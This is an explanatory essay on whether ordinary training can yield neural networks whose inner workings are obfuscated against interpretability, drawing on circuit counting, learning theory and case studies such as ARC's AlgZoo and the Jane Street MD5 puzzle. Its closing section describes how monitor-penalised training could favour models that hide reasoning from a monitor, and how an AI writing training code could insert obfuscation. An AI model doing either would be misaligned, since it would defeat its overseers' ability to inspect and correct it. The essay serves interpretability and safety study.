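Many circuits of 1,000 gates can compute the function "first AND (second OR third)". Specifying a gate takes about 24 bits, 4 for its type and 10 for each of its two inputs. A plain circuit computes the function with two gates and leaves the other 998 unconnected to the output. Only those two gates have to be right, so at least one in 2⁴⁸ of all 1,000-gate circuits is plain. A particular tangled arrangement of 200 gates requires about 4,800 bits to be right. Tangled arrangements of this size can therefore outnumber the plain ones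 only if more than about 2⁴⁷⁵² of them compute the function.

With three inputs there are only 256 possible functions, so tangled circuits will often compute the right one by chance, and they easily outnumber the plain circuits that compute it. If the circuit has 64 inputs and the function ignores 61 of them, tangled circuits compute it by chance much less often, and either kind could be more numerous.

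Canetti and colleagues' expectations about random equivalent circuits suggest that a typical reversible circuit on the list is tangled. But reversible circuits have no unused gates that one can delete. Neural networks are more like ordinary circuits in this respect, because they can contain neurons that later layers ignore.

The outputs of a cryptographic obfuscator, even taken together, could be rare among equivalent circuits. It can draw all its random choices from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, and nobody could efficiently tell the difference. It can then produce at most 2¹²⁸ versions of any circuit, each with a huge number of gates that must be exactly right. A circuit drawn at random from all equivalent circuits would have practically no chance of being one of them. Informal tangles need not be produced this way, so no similar limit applies to them.

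### Volume and simplicity in training

Network weights vary continuously, so we compare volumes instead of counting circuits. The volume hypothesis is that, among networks with low training loss, gradient descent is most likely to find the kind that occupies the most volume in the space of possible weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions. In the strongest, training is equivalent to choosing weights at random and keeping them with a probability that depends only on their loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume, even if it doesn't sample fairly within each region.

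Volume is also related to simplicity, because a network takes fewer bits to describe if its weights can change a lot without affecting what it does. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost identically to the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. This corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, though the true description may be shorter because their method tends to underestimate volumes. They also found that overfitted networks, which had learned their training data but generalised poorly, occupied smaller regions.

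*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared trained networks with random ones that also made no mistakes on the training data. Such random networks are far too rare to find by drawing weights at random, so the paper used a method from statistical physics, a random walk through the possible weights that is biased toward combinations of training and test accuracy it has rarely visited. The networks classified small images into ten categories and had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1.

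With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical random network in the basic design was 28.5 per cent accurate on new images, while networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, averaged 55.9 per cent. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0 and 81.7 per cent. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons, but for a deeper network on the same digits it grew slightly, from 6.5 percentage points with 300 images to 7.1 with 600.

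These results support the idea that training behaves more like a random draw as the data increase, at least for small networks. But Pakman and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy and did not examine how they worked. A readable network and a tangled one can be equally accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether training and random sampling produce equally tangled weights.

The evidence that networks are biased toward simplicity has a similar limitation. Pakman and colleagues review work suggesting that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. This work concerns simple behaviour, but the question for obfuscation is whether a network with simple behaviour also has simple weights. The counting example gives some reason to expect that it does, because a plain implementation leaves most of the weights free to vary and so occupies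 a large volume of weight space.

However, many small regions can have more total volume than one large region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes this point about solutions that generalise well, which may each occupy little volume but still dominate because there are so many. The same could be true of tangled implementations. Nobody has measured how much of the volume of weights that compute a given function belongs to plain versions and how much to tangled ones.

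Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive training methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, partly cancel the preference for volume. This would explain why these methods often generalise worse than plain SGD. If they are right, evidence from plain SGD may not apply to networks trained with Adam, such as most language models.

### From trained to defensible

These questions might seem avoidable because gradient descent is efficient. If it produced a network, an efficient algorithm must have learned that network's function. Christiano and colleagues prove that learnability implies defence, so it would seem that a defender can protect every trained network.

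The inference fails because learnability is a property of a class of functions. Any single function can be learned by an algorithm that ignores its data and prints that function. For the theorem to apply, one algorithm has to learn every function in the class, whatever the distribution of inputs. A successful training run shows only that one method found one function that did well on one dataset. If one-way functions exist, the class of all networks of a given large size isn't efficiently learnable, because it contains pseudorandom functions.

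We could try a narrower class, the networks that a particular training procedure can produce. The defender would then have to learn such a network from its outputs, which may be impossible even if the original training succeeded. For example, a procedure could start with weights that compute a pseudorandom function with a random key and then leave them almost unchanged. The procedure would be efficient, but nobody could efficiently learn the resulting networks from their outputs.

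Even when relearning works, it may reproduce the fault, as ARC fears it would with deceptive models. Suppose no past loan application lists a salary above a million, and the bank's model has learned to approve anyone who claims to earn ten million. The bank trains a second model on the first one's answers to ordinary applications. The second model may well approve the same claim, and the bank would see that the two models agree and conclude that nothing was wrong. Keeping such claims out of the second model's training data doesn't help, because both models reach this fault by generalising from ordinary applications.

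Kaneko's defender avoids part of this problem because it has labelled triggers. Without them, we can't conclude that anyone can defend a network just because training produced it.

### A starting point built for the purpose

Gradient descent can learn parities and much else if the starting weights are chosen carefully enough. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, considered random functions drawn from a known distribution, such as parities of random subsets. They proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn these functions to a given accuracy from a polynomial number of examples, then SGD can train some polynomial-size network, with specially constructed starting weights, to nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps.

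The starting network contains a simulated computer that stores its memory in some of the weights. The network is built so that the ordinary gradient step on each training example changes those weights to carry out the next part of the learning algorithm. To learn parities, the simulated computer can run an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination. The builder doesn't need to know which parity the network will learn. The same network can learn every distribution of functions that is learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples.

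This works because the network processes one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that when gradients are averaged over the whole distribution and a tiny amount of noise is added, no starting weights let training do noticeably better than guessing on random parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, for large n. For n = 400, that is about a trillion steps.

The simulated learning algorithm could also finish by obfuscating the program it had learned and erasing the original from its memory. The trained network would then answer by running the obfuscated version, and every change to its weights would have come from ordinary gradient descent. So any proof that gradient descent never produces an obfuscated program must assume something about its starting point. Abbe and Sandon similarly conclude that any proof of limits on what deep learning can learn needs further constraints.

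This would still be deliberate obfuscation, because someone would have to put both the learning algorithm and the obfuscator into the starting weights. Abbe and Sandon point out that asking whether a network can learn a function known in advance is meaningless, since one could set the weights to compute it. Their construction leaves the function open but fixes the method of learning in advance. A complete training history would include the starting weights, so an explainer could find the simulated computer there.

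Ordinary training starts from random weights, which are extremely unlikely to contain a working computer of this kind. The construction tolerates a small amount of noise. But Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD fails on parities if one adds enough noise to the starting weights and to each update, at least when small changes to the weights have only moderate effects. They conjecture that, from a random start, gradient descent cannot learn any function whose average squared correlation with a random network shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. Nobody has proved this. Like the parity results, the conjecture concerns which functions a network can learn, rather than how it implements them.

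When a company trains a base model further, the starting weights already perform a great deal of computation that the new training can use. These weights are neither random nor deliberately constructed to simulate a learning algorithm, so neither the conjecture about random starting weights nor the theorem about special ones covers this case.

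## What trained networks show so far

No theorem settles whether ordinary training can produce a network that resists explanation, so the most direct evidence comes from attempts to explain trained networks. People have explained a few very small networks in detail, but much less of any larger one. ARC observes that most trained networks "remain largely obfuscated to humans attempting to understand their inner workings". ARC uses "obfuscated" informally here, to mean that nobody has managed to explain the network, not that any obstacle to explaining it has been proved.

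### What a failure can show

When someone explains a network from its weights, we learn that the network has an explanation and that people can find it. We learn much less when nobody succeeds, because there may be no efficient way to find an explanation, or people may have used the wrong tools or given up too soon.

Failed attempts to explain neural networks are weaker evidence of difficulty than failed attempts to solve problems in cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but cryptographers believe it is, mainly because many people have spent decades looking for a fast method on ordinary computers without finding one. Those people were all working on the same precisely stated problem, whereas interpretability researchers study many different networks with new methods and often disagree about what would count as an explanation.

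Evidence of cryptographic obfuscation would have to be of a different kind, such as a record of the obfuscation or a proof that any efficient method of explaining the network would also solve a problem like learning with errors. The 2020 construction of iO comes with a proof of roughly this sort, but ordinary training does not.

### Arithmetic on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a small transformer that adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through this data, the network did well only on pairs it had seen. Then its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

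The network treats numbers as angles. On a clock face with 113 positions, adding a number means turning the hand, and a hand that passes the top starts again from 0. For an input a, the network stores the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number. It combines the two inputs with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

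With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The right answer to 100 + 50 is 37, but with k = 14 the answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing parts of the neurons' activity. If the formula is right, only ten patterns in that activity should matter, a sine and a cosine for each k. Removing everything else halved the network's loss, while removing the ten patterns made the network do worse than random guessing.

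*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicted that exact analysis of other operations would be challenging. Multiplication networks appeared to use all the frequencies (values of k), with no clear pattern, but Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the researchers who reported this had put the numbers in the wrong order.

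Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. The powers of 2 modulo 11, listed in an earlier section, work the same way. There, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so their product is 2⁷, which is 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the network's 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency, whereas none did with the numbers in their usual order.

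Finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which is hard for large primes. But with only 112 numbers, the network can memorise the exponents.

Nguyen's evidence is weaker than that of Nanda and colleagues. His short workshop paper doesn't test the mechanism by removing frequencies, and the mechanism appeared in only about 80 per cent of training runs with other random seeds. The paper still shows that failing to explain a network can prove little about whether it has structure. The network had looked unstructured because of a choice the researchers made, and sorting a list revealed its structure. Nguyen knew which order to try because he knew the network was multiplying. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows what the equivalent step would be.

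Networks can also perform the same task in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for modular addition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all tracked with 100 per cent accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest group of neurons that could perform the task had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

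This is modest evidence against obfuscation in such networks, because the difference could be measured. As with the two multipliers, iO would have hidden such a difference between equivalent networks of equal size.

### A network that picks the largest number

Even a network that people understand can contain parts they can't explain. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Each network divides its attention among the four numbers and copies the ones it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. A 63 therefore gets about 93 per cent of the attention when the other three numbers are all 60, but only about 53 per cent when they are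 all 62.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives its exact accuracy. A proof that treats the attention and the copying separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Another proof uses more of the account and takes about 2 million operations, but it guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

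The guarantee weakens because of small irregularities in the weights. The main pattern in the attention weights is around 600 times stronger than the next one, so the irregularities hardly affect what the network does. But a proof that doesn't include how they combine must allow for the most harmful combination. Without one refinement in its treatment of the irregularities, the 2-million-operation proof's guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent.

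ARC built a heuristic explanation of the same network that roughly follows the 95.3 per cent proof but approximates the irregularities instead of assuming the worst. ARC says the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are, though its announcement gives no figures. This supports ARC's view that proof is too strict a standard, but it also means that the irregularities are harmless only if nobody has deliberately arranged them to cause damage.

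### Opaque with 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For a list of two numbers, a network with 10 weights is wrong about once in 13,000 runs. ARC derived this error rate from the weights with a handful of operations, while measuring it would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation comes to about 40 bits in surprise accounting. ARC's test for full understanding is whether this figure matches how much selection the training had to do, and ARC thinks it plausibly does. ARC also "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

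The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. ARC found that the values of two of these neurons always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, one neuron's new value is the sum of the pair's previous values. The other's is the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the inputs 1.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the pair holds 0 and 1.2, then 1.2 and 0, then 1.2 and 0.8.

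Three more neurons build on this pair to track the largest number so far with one position left out. ARC extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to anything in the handmade version. It also couldn't use its understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute.

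Readers made some progress in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One closely approximated the activity of four neurons using the largest and second-largest numbers seen so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, and described the network's state as a spiral whose angle encodes a position in the list. By April 2026, neither had produced the estimate ARC had asked for.

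A network with 432 weights is far too small to contain the output of any known cryptographic obfuscator, yet months of work have not explained it. We should therefore expect many attempts at explanation to fail even if training never produces anything like iO. This means that failing to explain a large language model is very weak evidence that it contains cryptographic obfuscation. Even without such obfuscation, the model may be just as hard to explain with today's methods.

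### Features and heads in language models

GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 124 million weights, nearly 300,000 times as many as the network that ARC couldn't explain. Researchers usually look for the parts of such a model that are responsible for one behaviour, rather than trying to explain the whole model at once.

A standard example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, units that move information from one word to another. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the study of recurrent networks, also tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 heads with the most influence on this task. By its criterion, three heads are enough for the task. In five models with the same design, trained the same way from different random seeds, two heads are enough. These results cover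 only one kind of sentence.

Researchers can study more of a model with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) reviews this work, including a dictionary of more than thirty million features for a commercial model and a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which led to Austin. According to the review, researchers have located only a handful of such chains by hand.

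A dictionary reproduces the model's activity only approximately, leaving an error that none of its features explains. The error could be noise, or it could contain features that the dictionary has missed. Even a small error matters, as the transformers that pick the largest number show, because a guarantee about the model would have to allow for the worst that the unexplained part could do. A rare hidden exception could be in that part without noticeably affecting the dictionary's performance on ordinary text. But the error is not evidence that the model contains anything hidden, since any imperfect dictionary leaves some error.

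### A hash function in plain sight

A network can contain real cryptography and still be explainable. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which built a network by hand and published all its weights. The network outputs 0 for almost any text, much like the circuit E from the hidden-exception argument, which outputs 1 on almost every input.

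A student named Alex noticed at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained the network. He worked out that its last two layers compare a 16-byte value with a stored one and give a nonzero output only if they are equal. He reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 but still couldn't trace what the rest of it did, and automatic solvers couldn't find an input that gave a nonzero output.

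He finally succeeded by guessing what the network computed. The widths of its layers repeated in 32 identical blocks, so he suspected a hash function, which turns any text into a short string and is hard to reverse. He compared the network's activity with the outputs of common hash functions, and MD5 matched. Knowing the function didn't tell him which text produced the stored value. He found that text only because Jane Street had deliberately chosen two English words, which he could look for with a large enough word list.

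Alex found an explanation because the network computed something that people had already written down. A trained network may use a method that nobody has described, in which case an investigator would have nothing to recognise. The puzzle also suggests that an obfuscated circuit rewritten as neurons, with weights of 1 and −1, would look as artificial as the puzzle's network unless someone disguised it further.

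### GPT-2 with a scrambled vocabulary

Some companies want to run language models on other people's computers without revealing the text. Encryption strong enough for this is slow, so researchers have proposed faster disguises, such as shuffling a model's internal values or applying secret linear maps to the vectors that represent words. Florencio and Barton asked whether interpretability tools still work on a model disguised this way.

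Florencio and Barton tested only a simple version. GPT-2 represents text as a series of numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They shuffled the numbering at random and trained a new model of GPT-2's size from scratch on 10 billion renumbered tokens, rather than scrambling the weights of a finished model. They compared the new model with the original GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

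Activation patching, one of the tools used, copies internal activity from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one to test whether this corrects the answer. It still located the main steps. In both models, information moved from the second mention of the subject to the end of the sentence. In the new model, the pattern was more diffuse, later layers contributed more, and the roles of individual heads were less clear. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a second tool, which measures how much each part of the model favours the right name. According to the abstract, the tool's token-level results became too noisy to reconstruct the user's text, but the results section reports that the same heads dominated in both models.

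That last result is hard to believe, because the numbering of the 12 heads in each layer is arbitrary. Even if the new model's important heads were in the same layers as before, with two in layer 9, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, the chance that all four would also have the same numbers is about one in 9,500.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the disguise. Starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every token number, so training on renumbered text is the same as ordinary training with one table of weights in a different order. Any other difference between the two models must come from something else, such as their random seeds or training data. The original GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while Florencio and Barton used educational texts.

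These disguises are far weaker than iO and come with no comparable guarantee. Renumbering the vocabulary is a substitution cipher, which anyone with enough text could start to break by counting the most common tokens. Shuffling neurons leaves all their connections intact, and rotating word vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged. Florencio and Barton cite attacks that recover nearly 100 per cent of users' text from shuffled internal values.

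### Hiding without a human designer

Nobody designs a trained network's weights, which might seem to make deliberate hiding impossible. There are two reasons to be less sure.

Training that penalises what a monitor detects can favour networks that hide it from the monitor. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the graders that score a model's attempts during its reinforcement learning do not have access to the chain of thought.

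A penalty of this kind changes the earlier argument about gradient descent, which assumed a loss that depends only on a network's answers. If the loss also depends on what a monitor finds, training can push the network towards whatever the monitor misses. The same could happen with an interpretability tool, or with ARC's plan to train networks until its estimate of catastrophic behaviour is low enough, if the estimate left out something the network could exploit. But getting past the monitor used in training is a weaker requirement than cryptographic obfuscation, which has to withstand every efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A penalty from one monitor doesn't push the network towards meeting that stronger requirement.

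The second reason is that AI systems now help build AI systems, so a designer need not be human. An AI system that writes training code could in principle choose special starting weights or add a step that obfuscates the finished network. Like a human engineer, it would find iO far too slow for a large network, and a complete training history would include its code. Ordinary scrambling would take much less computation and might defeat today's tools, but there would be no proof that it would defeat better ones. AI systems can also help explain networks. Alex used ChatGPT to list common hash functions and Gemini to write a version of MD5 that he could compare with the network neuron by neuron.

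Pressure from monitors and AI designers is a reason to look for hidden structure even when no person put it there, but it is not evidence that any trained network contains cryptographic obfuscation.
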